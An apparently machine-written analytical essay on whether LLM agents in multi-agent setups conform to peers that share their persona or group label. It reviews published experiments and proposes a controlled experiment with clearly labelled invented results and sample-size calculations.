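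An agent that doesn't know which answer is its own has to weigh them equally. With a weight of 1.5 for each, it would adopt the peer's answer 39% of the time and keep its own 50% of the time. Choi and colleagues define their identity bias coefficient as the difference between the two situations:

bias coefficient = (adoption rate − keeping rate, identities shown) − (adoption rate − keeping rate, identities hidden)

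In the example, the coefficient is 0 − (−11), or 11 percentage points. A positive value means that knowing the identities moves the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative value means it moves the agent towards its own. The table gives the results for medical exam questions on which the agent and its peer disagreed.

| Model | Adopts peer's answer, identities shown | Keeps own, identities shown | Adopts peer's answer, identities hidden | Keeps own, identities hidden | Bias coefficient |
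|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% | 30.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% | −1.5 |
| Qwen-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% | 40.8 |
| Qwen-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% | 58.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% | 20.0 |

The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. For Qwen-32B on the medical questions, hiding identities reduced switches from a right answer to a wrong one by 64% and switches from a wrong answer to a right one by 15%. But the accuracy of the group's final vote stayed about the same across the experiments.

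Identity therefore matters, though the coefficient may overstate how much. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer last and includes a request for an update "based on the following other agents' opinions". The anonymous prompt hides the identities, but it also changes this wording and the order. Some agents may have followed the peer because the standard prompt seemed to instruct them to.

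The experiment can't show whether *shared* identity matters, because it compares an agent's own answer with a peer's answer, not an in-group peer's answer with an out-group peer's. In the main experiment, all the agents had the same model and persona, so there was no out-group. The test in which Lei and colleagues hid the sources' personas has a similar limit.

Choi and colleagues also ran debates in which the agents had different personas, such as doctor, programmer and mathematician. The coefficient fell for all three models they tested, for example from 58.4 to 39.0 points for Qwen-32B. This drop does not establish that agents follow peers with the same persona more. The prompts never mentioned the peer's persona, so a receiver could detect a match only from the message itself. Agents with some personas may also have held on to their own answers more firmly than others, which is a receiver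 effect.

Agents didn't defer more to the doctor on the medical questions either. With identities shown, they adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the general assistant's in 64%. The two personas were about equally accurate when answering alone. These percentages could come from as few as 23 disagreements for the doctor and 14 for the general assistant, so they are weak evidence about which persona agents prefer.

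### Shuffling the labels

A better way to separate identity from style is to give agents false identities. Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues did this in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They formed groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents from three, four or five families of open-weight models: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM. The agents played two games in which the whole group was meant to reach a decision:

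- In Leader Election, every agent votes for a leader each round. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds.
- In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent each round. A removal needs about two-thirds of the votes, and the group succeeds once it has shrunk to the size of its smallest original family.

Each round, an agent sent a message to two others of its choice and saw only the messages addressed to it. The agents had no personas or private goals. Some groups saw no model family labels, while others saw every agent's true family. In the shuffled condition, every agent had a false family label. For example, an agent running on Qwen might be told it was a Gemma agent, while the other agents labeled Gemma ran on Nemotron or GPT-OSS. This agent should side with the others running on Qwen if agents respond to writing style, or with the others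 labeled Gemma if they respond to the label.

The researchers also replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, which they rotated between families from run to run.

To find out who sided with whom, Del Giudice and colleagues drew an agreement graph for each run, with the agents as nodes. The link from agent A to agent B grows stronger each time A sends B its vote and B's next vote matches it. A standard algorithm, which doesn't use the labels, then divides the graph into clusters with many strong links inside them and few between them.

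Adjusted mutual information measures how well these clusters match a given grouping, such as the true families or the names shown. Mutual information is how much knowing an agent's cluster helps in guessing its label. Small groups produce some overlap by luck, so the adjusted version subtracts it:

adjusted mutual information = (observed information − information expected by chance) ÷ (maximum information − information expected by chance)

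A score of 1 means the clusters match the grouping exactly, and a score near 0 means they match no better than chance. The table shows average scores for nine agents, three from each family.

| Labels shown | Grouping compared with the clusters | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| True family names | True families | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.35 | 0.69 |
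| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| One colour per family | Colours shown | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Shuffled colours | True families | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The clusters matched the announced labels much more than the true families. With 12 agents in equal groups, the scores in Leader Election were 0.23 for the shuffled names and 0.04 for the true families. In Exclusion, they were 0.58 and 0.03. Clustering was significant in all 24 experiments with family names and in none of the 12 without labels.

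In the unlabelled runs, the agents didn't sort by family, even though they still wrote their own messages and could have followed familiar prose. Reputation can't fully explain the clusters, because the colours had no reputation.

Most agents in the shuffled runs apparently had no better information than the label about which family they belonged to, so these runs did not quite test a label against an identity that the agents knew to be theirs. When asked, models without a label named their own family in only 35% of answers. Models with a false label repeated the false name in 78% of answers and gave the true one in 11%.

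### Style follows the model and votes follow the label

Del Giudice and colleagues also measured style directly in groups of 12. They calculated how probable one agent's messages were under another agent's model:

style score = total log-probability of the peer's messages ÷ number of characters

This score is similar to perplexity, except that higher scores mean more familiar text, and dividing by characters makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare. The researchers subtracted the average score for peers in other groups from the average for peers in the agent's own group. The gap was at most 0.07 nats (natural-logarithm units) per character. The gap followed the true families even when the labels were shuffled.

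Their second score measures how ready an agent is to cast the same vote as a peer:

adoption score = average log-probability per token of the peer's vote, given what the agent has read before responding

Without labels, this score differed very little between peers in the agent's own group and other peers. The gap grew with true labels. With shuffled labels, it followed the names shown instead of the true families.

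The style gap can't explain the clusters, because it stayed with the true families when the votes moved to the false labels. The researchers also rule it out because of its size, but this is a weaker argument, since 0.07 nats per character is not obviously small. Over a 200-character message it adds up to 14 nats, which makes the message about a million times more probable.

The adoption gap also varies between models, which the average does not show. In Leader Election with equal groups, GPT-OSS agents had a gap of 0.10 without labels and 0.23 with true ones. In Exclusion with true labels, their gap was −0.07, so they were slightly less inclined to vote like peers with the same label. Overall, the results are strong evidence that labels influence votes, but not that they affect every model in the same way.

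Style may also matter more in other settings. These agents exchanged short messages about votes, and model families probably differ less in how they write such messages than a pirate persona and a librarian persona do. The experiment also doesn't rule out repetition of the label as an explanation.

### Coordination without favouritism

Neither game has a correct answer. An agent in Leader Election has to back someone, and if no candidate is better than the others, a shared label is a convenient way to choose. Agents may use the label to coordinate, just as two people who haven't agreed on where to meet in a city may both go to the main station. Backing a candidate with the same label therefore doesn't necessarily show that an agent favors its own group.

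The label is even more convenient in Exclusion. With three groups of three, the game ends when three agents remain, which is the size of one group. Agents are told "you WIN" when few enough agents are left, but not whether removed agents also win. To survive, an agent needs allies, and the labels already mark out a group of the right size. This may be why the clusters were much clearer in Exclusion than in Leader Election.

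The agents' messages fit this explanation. One agent that ran on Qwen but was labelled GPT said it would switch its vote to create "a unified Gpt front". In the balanced Exclusion runs with 12 agents, the word "team" appeared 440 times with shuffled labels and 310 times with true ones.

But labels made it harder for the whole group to agree. In Leader Election with 12 agents, the success rate fell from 99% without labels to 86% with true labels, and the number of rounds rose by 46%. In Exclusion with 12 agents, success fell from 82.5% to 50%. The harm from labels was not significantly different when the families were unequal in size, even though agents that only wanted to agree could have all sided with the largest family. This is moderate evidence that agents preferred their own label and weren't just looking for any way to agree. It isn't conclusive, because an agent might sensibly start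 with the allies who are easiest to recruit, even if the group ends up divided when every agent does this.

Another difficulty in using these results as evidence of conformity is that the candidates have labels too. If every "Qwen" agent prefers a "Qwen" leader, these agents will vote alike even if their messages don't influence each other. The adoption score doesn't rule this out, since it includes peers whose messages the agent never received.

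The clusters also depend on whom agents choose to contact. An agent that writes only to peers with its own label can create links only with them, even if they are no easier to persuade than anyone else. Montrey and Shultz's experiment had the same problem because players chose whose guesses to look at.

### Questions with a right answer

Leader Election has no correct answer, so Del Giudice and colleagues repeated it with GPQA-Diamond, a subset of 198 GPQA questions. In each round, every agent states its answer and votes for a representative. The group submits the answer that the representative holds when elected, which gives agents a reason to vote for whoever seems to be right.

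The clusters still followed the labels. With equal groups of nine or 12 agents, the scores were 0.40 and 0.35 with true family names, and 0.02 for both sizes without labels. With shuffled names, the clusters matched the names shown (0.30 and 0.31) more closely than the true families (0.14 and 0.13).

This only partly weakens the coordination explanation. Several agents may hold the same answer, and the label can then decide between equally good candidates. The researchers also built the agreement graph from votes for a representative, not from answers to the science question, so the clusters show whom the agents supported. An agent can support a peer with the same label without changing its own answer. In one run, a GPT-OSS agent labelled Gemma kept its correct answer and voted for another "Gemma" agent, which it described as "similar to me".

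The success rates are also inconclusive. Groups of nine agents answered 82% of questions correctly without labels and 75% with true labels. For groups of 12, the rate fell from 72% to 64%. But a group also fails if it doesn't elect anyone in time, so deadlock may explain part of the drop, rather than agents adopting wrong answers.

A run with true labels shows how a label could lead to conformity. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but decided to vote for another Qwen agent that held C, because "Qwen models are usually reliable". It wrote only to that agent and one other Qwen agent. Both replied with C, and it changed its answer to C. The group later elected the agent it had backed and submitted the wrong answer. But its stated reason was competence, which a model family's name may suggest and a colour can't. The agents stated an answer in every round, so a graph of those answers in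 the runs with shuffled labels would show more directly whether answers spread between agents that share only a label.

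## Control conditions that would settle the claim

Published studies test personas, random labels and repeated words separately, with different questions, models and numbers of sources. To find out why agents follow others with the same persona, researchers would have to compare personas, random labels and repeated words in one experiment. Nobody has run the experiment proposed here, and its sample prompts and results are fictional.

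### What stays the same

The researchers choose multiple-choice questions that a model answers differently across repeated attempts on its own, so that a label could influence its answers.

New questions are safer than a famous task such as Asch's lines, because a model's training data may describe how people behave in the famous task. Bose gave Llama 3.3 70B an agreeable persona and told it that it was taking part in an Asch experiment. The model gave the majority's wrong answer in 46.2% of trials with Asch's lines, but in only 3.8% when invented strings of symbols replaced the lines.

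The receiver first answers each question alone. The source gives a particular wrong answer if the receiver was right, and the right answer if the receiver was wrong. The receiver then sees the question again in a fresh conversation, together with the source's answer. The researchers reuse each first answer in all of that receiver's trials, so its matching and mixed trials cover the same questions. Each receiver also answers a second time without a source, because some answers will change anyway.

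Every condition builds on the same text:

> Which of these metals melts at the lowest temperature? A: gallium. B: tin. C: lead. D: zinc. Another participant answered B and gave this reason: "Solder often contains tin because it melts so easily." Reply with one letter.

The correct answer is gallium, though a strong model would need a harder question. The text includes only one source because, with two, even a slight preference can decide the choice. This effect probably inflated the two-source results of Lei and colleagues.

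### The seven conditions

The table shows what each condition adds for one sample receiver. The experiment also includes the reverse cases, such as a receiver who is Green or a bus driver, so that every label and persona appears equally often on both sides.

| Condition | Added about the receiver | Added about the source |
|---|---|---|
| No identities | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random labels | "You are in Group Blue. A random draw divided participants between Group Blue and Group Green." | "This participant is in Group Blue" (or "Group Green") |
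| Irrelevant personas | "You are a florist." | "This participant is a florist" (or "a bus driver") |
| Relevant personas | "You are a chemist." | "This participant is a chemist" (or "a jeweller", "a florist", "a bus driver") |
| Shared server | "You are on Server Blue. A random draw divided participants between Server Blue and Server Green." | "This participant is on Server Blue" (or "Server Green") |
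| Style crossed with persona | "You are a pirate." | "This participant is a pirate" (or "a librarian"), with the reason in either character's voice |
| Receiver without a persona | Nothing | "This participant is a florist" (or any of the other three professions) |

The persona instruction is deliberately short because extra detail can give agents other reasons to conform. Li and colleagues also told agents to mirror their persona's "knowledge and abilities", which gives a florist a reason to copy another florist. Bose warns that telling an agent its persona "values group harmony highly" is very close to telling it to conform, so its conformity may only show that the model follows instructions.

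To make sure the personas are irrelevant to the questions, human raters and a model without a persona estimate before the experiment how likely a florist and a bus driver are to answer each question correctly. The researchers keep only the questions for which the two estimates are about equal. A model can deny a stereotype and still act on it, as ChatGPT-3.5 did with disability and mathematics, so the researchers also check that florist and bus driver receivers are about equally accurate alone, and that a receiver without a persona follows florists and bus drivers equally often.

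**Relevant personas.** Chemists and jewellers both know about metals, while florists and bus drivers have no particular reason to. Using all 16 pairings of these four personas means that expertise and shared persona can vary independently. If a chemist receiver sees a chemist in one trial and a jeweller in another, the two have equal expertise, but only the first shares its persona. If it sees a jeweller and then a florist, neither shares its persona, and only their expertise differs.

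One control condition assigns agents to servers instead of groups. The prompts differ only in the words "group" and "server", so "Blue" appears equally often in both. If repetition causes the conformity, a shared server should have as much influence as a shared group. But two agents on the same server also have something in common, so a model might treat the server as a kind of group.

An additional version of the random labels condition therefore keeps the shared group but never puts the word "Blue" next to the source's answer. The instructions assign even-numbered participants to Group Blue and odd-numbered ones to Group Green, and the source is identified only as "participant 14". The receiver can work out from the number that the source is in its own group.

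One control crosses writing style with persona. A receiver with a pirate persona sees the same reason about solder in a pirate's or a librarian's voice, from a source introduced as either one. This resembles the shuffled model names in *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, but here the researchers control the style as well as the label. They can use that paper's style score to confirm that the pirate receiver finds pirate prose more predictable. A source whose voice doesn't match its introduction may seem untrustworthy, but this effect should largely cancel out because each introduction appears once with a matching voice and once with a mismatched one.

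A receiver with no persona can't share one with the source, so any preference it shows for agents with a chemist persona is an effect of the source's persona. Soffer and colleagues did something similar when they left the receiver's safety credential unstated.

In a separate conversation, the researchers also ask receivers with and without personas how likely each source is to be right, from 0% to 100%. If florists give higher estimates for florists and bus drivers for bus drivers, the shared persona may increase conformity by making the source seem more competent. The researchers use a separate conversation because thinking about a source's accuracy could change the receiver's answer.

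### Published guidance on validity

*The PIMMUR Principles* offers guidance for experiments that use groups of language models to study society. It sets six requirements:

- Agents have different backgrounds.
- They affect one another.
- They remember earlier rounds.
- Their instructions don't dictate the result.
- They don't recognise the experiment.
- Researchers compare the outcome with data about real people.

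The proposed experiment would fail several of these, because it has only one round and its sources are scripts that never react to anyone. But the guidance covers claims about human society and explicitly exempts studies of whether a group of machines behaves in a certain way. The same-persona claim is about machines, so these failures matter less.

Soffer and colleagues defend scripted sources by arguing that a model receives every other agent's answer as text anyway. A live agent's answers would also vary with its accuracy and what it had read, making it harder to tell what caused a difference. I agree that scripts are better for finding the cause, but they leave open whether the effect grows or fades as real agents talk to each other.

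Two of the requirements apply to any experiment of this kind, and one is that the instructions shouldn't dictate the result. A sentence in the prompt fails the paper's test if the experiment would still work without it but the effect would probably disappear. In one study of fake news, the prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. When the PIMMUR researchers deleted that instruction, the share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33%.

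The same test helps with group labels. Under the paper's test, an experimenter may include the factor under study but may not tell agents to pay attention to it. A prompt can therefore include "You are in Group Blue" but not "remember which side you are on."

The other requirement is that models don't recognise the experiment. They may well recognise a prompt with random groups and another participant's answer, as they did with most conformity studies. The researchers should show each version of the prompt to several models, ask what it is testing, and check whether the effect is weaker in versions fewer models recognise.

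### What each explanation predicts

The next table gives the match effect each explanation predicts if no other explanation applies. The last row instead shows which sources a receiver without a persona would follow. The table omits the condition with no identities because it only provides the baseline rate.

| Condition | Shared category | Task content | Familiar style | Repeated words | Popular source |
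|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Positive | Zero | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Random labels, group shown by number | Positive | Zero | Zero | Zero | Zero |
| Irrelevant personas | Positive | Zero | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Relevant personas, equal expertise | Positive | Zero | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Shared server | Zero | Zero | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| Style crossed with persona | Positive for the persona | Zero | Positive for the voice | Positive for the persona | Zero |
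| Receiver without a persona | Follows all equally | Follows experts more | Follows all equally | Follows all equally | Follows the popular persona more |

The shared-category and repeated-words explanations lead to the same prediction in most rows. Only the conditions with a shared server and with groups shown by number can separate them, and none of the published experiments on conformity includes either condition. Task content and popularity both create a preference that all receivers share, so they produce no match effect.

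The table leaves out the possibility that an agent with a florist persona might predict that another florist would think as it does, even about metals. This would produce a match effect for personas but not for random labels or servers. Billig and Tajfel separated this kind of similarity from category membership by assigning boys to groups with a coin toss.

### An invented set of results

Suppose that receivers adopt a wrong answer in 20% of trials when nobody has an identity, and that the other conditions turn out as follows:

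| Comparison | Same | Different | Match effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Random labels, group shown by number | 21% | 18% | 3 points |
| Shared server | 20% | 19% | 1 point |
| Irrelevant personas | 26% | 18% | 8 points |
| Relevant personas, equal expertise | 33% | 25% | 8 points |
| Voice, whatever the announced persona | 23% | 20% | 3 points |

A receiver without a persona follows chemists and jewellers in 32% of trials, and florists and bus drivers in 18%.

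Random labels have an effect of 4 points. Repetition can't explain much of it, because a shared server adds only 1 point and the effect is still 3 points when the group's name doesn't appear beside the answer. So in this example, a bare category makes receivers conform more.

Sharing an irrelevant persona has twice the effect of sharing a random label. Expertise can't explain the difference, since nobody expects florists to know more about metals than bus drivers do. Style can't explain it either, because the messages are identical. About half of the persona effect therefore seems to depend on something a shared persona provides that a shared colour doesn't, such as the expectation that another florist will think similarly.

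A less careful experiment could overstate in-group favouritism. Chemist receivers follow chemists in 40% of trials and florists in 18%. Of this 22-point gap, 14 points come from expertise, which sways every receiver, and 8 come from sharing a persona. If the agents had also written their own messages, a familiar style might have added a few more points. A researcher could then report a 25-point gap as in-group favouritism, although sharing a bare category accounts for only about 4 of those points.

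### From "can cause" to "does cause"

If random labels increase conformity, categorisation can produce conformity in language models. But this wouldn't show that categorisation makes agents follow others with the same persona, because they could be doing so for another reason.

To connect the label effect to the persona effect, we have to compare their sizes under the same conditions. If a random label has about as much influence as an irrelevant persona, category is enough to explain the persona effect. If the label has less influence, as in the invented results, category probably explains only part of it. If the label has no effect but the persona does, that is evidence against the categorisation account, provided that the receiver noticed the label.

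The published match effects for colours and personas can't be compared with each other, because the experiments also differed in the number of sources and in whether the receiver had to explain its answer.

Even within one experiment, subtracting the label effect from the persona effect is only a rough guide, because "florist" may be a more vivid category than "Group Blue". The 4 extra points could then also come from categorisation. Researchers could check this by giving each agent both a persona and a random label. If both work through a preference for one's own category, sharing both should raise conformity by less than the sum of the two separate effects, whereas if they work in different ways, the increase is more likely to equal that sum.

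### Two objections

**A persona can't be separated from its content.** Someone who knows nothing about flowers and has none of a florist's typical tastes or habits isn't a florist. Critics may therefore say that a test that removes this content no longer tests the persona.

I think a persona can't be separated from its content, but this is a bigger problem for the same-persona claim than for the proposed experiment. If so, persona experiments alone can't show that agents follow each other because they belong to the same group. The proposed experiment makes the content irrelevant to the question, without removing all of it, and measures how much conformity remains.

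Made-up professions would provide an intermediate case. An agent told "You are a drovic" has a persona-like label with no stereotype attached. If drovics conform to each other about as much as florists do, the content of the florist persona probably matters little. A developer who only wants to know whether identical personas weaken a review can skip these controls and measure the total effect.

**A null result may mean that the label was too weak.** A receiver might overlook one sentence about Group Blue or treat it as irrelevant. The first check is to ask the receiver, in a separate conversation, which group it is in and whether the source belongs to the same group.

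The second control is to use the same labels in a task where they are likely to have an effect, such as dividing points between two strangers. If the label changes how a model divides points but not which answers it adopts, the null result for conformity can't be explained by the label having no effect on the model. If the label changes neither, we learn much less. Some recent models split points evenly whatever the labels, so this check won't work for every model.

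Researchers can also test whether repeated mentions of the groups increase conformity. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen found that shared history had little or no effect on three models even after 20 rounds, so too little exposure is unlikely to explain the result. A conformity experiment could mention the groups once, three times or ten times, with the server condition repeating its words just as often. The added text should only repeat the fact of membership, because an appeal to loyalty would amount to instructing the receiver.

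### Analysing the results

The main quantity is the match effect, which removes the receiver and source effects. In percentage points, however, these two effects can combine to look like a match effect. Suppose sources with persona Y are much more persuasive than sources with persona X, and receivers with persona Y give way more easily:

| | Source X | Source Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Receiver X** | 5% | 27% |
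| **Receiver Y** | 12% | 50% |

Conformity averages 27.5% in matching pairs and 19.5% in mixed pairs, a match effect of 8 points, even though neither persona favours its own kind. For both receivers, replacing source X with source Y multiplies the odds of conforming by about seven. (The odds are the probability of conforming divided by the probability of not conforming.) Because the odds start higher for receiver Y, the same multiplication adds more percentage points for Y than for X.

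The analysis should therefore also use the logarithm of the odds, which turns multiplication into addition:

log-odds of conforming = average + receiver effect + source effect + match effect + question effect

In this example, the match effect is then about zero. The problem doesn't arise with Soffer and colleagues' colours, because neither colour group was noticeably more persuasive or more yielding, but it does arise with personas that differ in expertise.

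The analysis includes a question effect because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. This should be a random effect, which treats the questions as a sample from a larger pool. Otherwise, a result that depends on a few odd questions could look general. The analysis should also let the match effect vary between questions. Running the same prompt 20 times doesn't give 20 independent trials, and if the model always picks its most probable answer, the repeats add almost no information.

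The same reasoning applies to models when the claim is about language models in general. Each model provides one estimate of the match effect, and the analysis tests whether the average across models differs from zero. Thousands of trials on one model can only show how that model behaves.

The proposed experiment should use at least four wordings of the credential, chosen in advance, and report the result for each. Calculated from Soffer and colleagues' conformity rates, the match effect is about 8.9 points for the credential "safety-aligned" and 4.7 for "safety-audited". Testing only one of these wordings would have given an estimate about 2 points above or below their average.

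A model may refuse more often when a prompt mentions groups. The researchers should count refusals separately in every condition, then calculate the match effect twice, once treating every refusal as conformity and once treating none as conformity. If the two results lead to different conclusions, the experiment is inconclusive for that model.

**Right and wrong sources.** Trials in which the source is right need separate results from trials in which it is wrong, because conforming to a correct answer is useful. In Li and colleagues' problem-solving task, Gemini agents without personas abandoned a right answer in 28% of trials and a wrong one in 54%. They evidently responded to the quality of the arguments as well as to disagreement itself.

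A shared persona could make a receiver more likely to adopt any answer from an agent with the same persona, or mainly wrong answers. Suppose it raises the adoption rates for correct and wrong answers by 8 percentage points each, and the source is right in 70% of the disagreements in which one of the two agents is right. Over 100 such disagreements, the receiver would gain an average of 5.6 correct answers and lose 2.4. The same increases would lower the receiver's accuracy if the source were usually wrong.

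With this many conditions, some differences will look significant by chance. Chen corrected for 1,115 tests at once. It would be simpler to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as supporting evidence. That comparison would test whether the match effect is larger for irrelevant personas than for random labels.

**Evidence for no effect.** A difference that isn't significant may only mean the experiment was too small. An equivalence test can show whether the effect is close enough to zero to ignore. Researchers set bounds beforehand, such as 3 percentage points in either direction, and claim there is no meaningful effect only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within them. Chen used bounds of 1 point on a task with ten points to divide, so those bounds don't carry over to conformity rates.

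### How many trials it would take

Soffer and colleagues' models conformed in 13.3% of trials without labels and 16.4% when the sources shared their colour. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a difference, at the usual two-sided significance level of 5%, a researcher needs this many independent trials in each condition:

trials per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

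Here p₁ and p₂ are the two conformity rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. With the actual figures:

7.84 × (0.133 × 0.867 + 0.164 × 0.836) ÷ 0.031² ≈ 2,060

The gap between Blue sources (16.4%) and Green ones (4.2%) is much easier to detect, and fewer than 100 trials per condition would be enough.

Using the same questions in both conditions reduces the number needed, because only questions on which the receiver's response changes provide evidence about the effect. Suppose a shared colour makes the receiver start conforming on 5.1% of all questions and stop conforming on 2.0%. About 580 questions, each tested in both conditions, would then be enough to detect the same 3.1-point difference.

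Comparing the sizes of two effects takes more data than detecting either one. In the invented results, about 420 independent trials per condition would be enough to detect the 8-point effect of irrelevant personas. Showing that this effect is larger than the 4-point effect of random labels would take about 3,200 trials in each of the four conditions. An equivalence test with bounds of 3 points would need about 3,050 per condition if the conformity rate were 20%. Pairing the questions would lower all of these figures.

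More trials can't make up for too few models. Soffer and colleagues ran up to 10,800 trials per condition, but their confidence interval for the 3.1-point increase runs from 0.3 to 6.0 points because the 12 models responded differently. That width implies that the effect has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points between models, so a researcher would need about 19 models for an 80% chance of detecting the average increase. Five would probably be enough to detect the 12-point gap between Blue and Green.

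The experiment is feasible. It requires 41 versions of each question, including those for the groups shown by number. If the receiver first answers about half of 1,200 questions correctly, each version would have about 600 trials with a wrong source. If the researchers divide the questions among the four wordings, 19 models would need about 935,000 calls, plus those for the answers given alone and the estimates of each source's accuracy, compared with 3.3 million calls in Chen's study.
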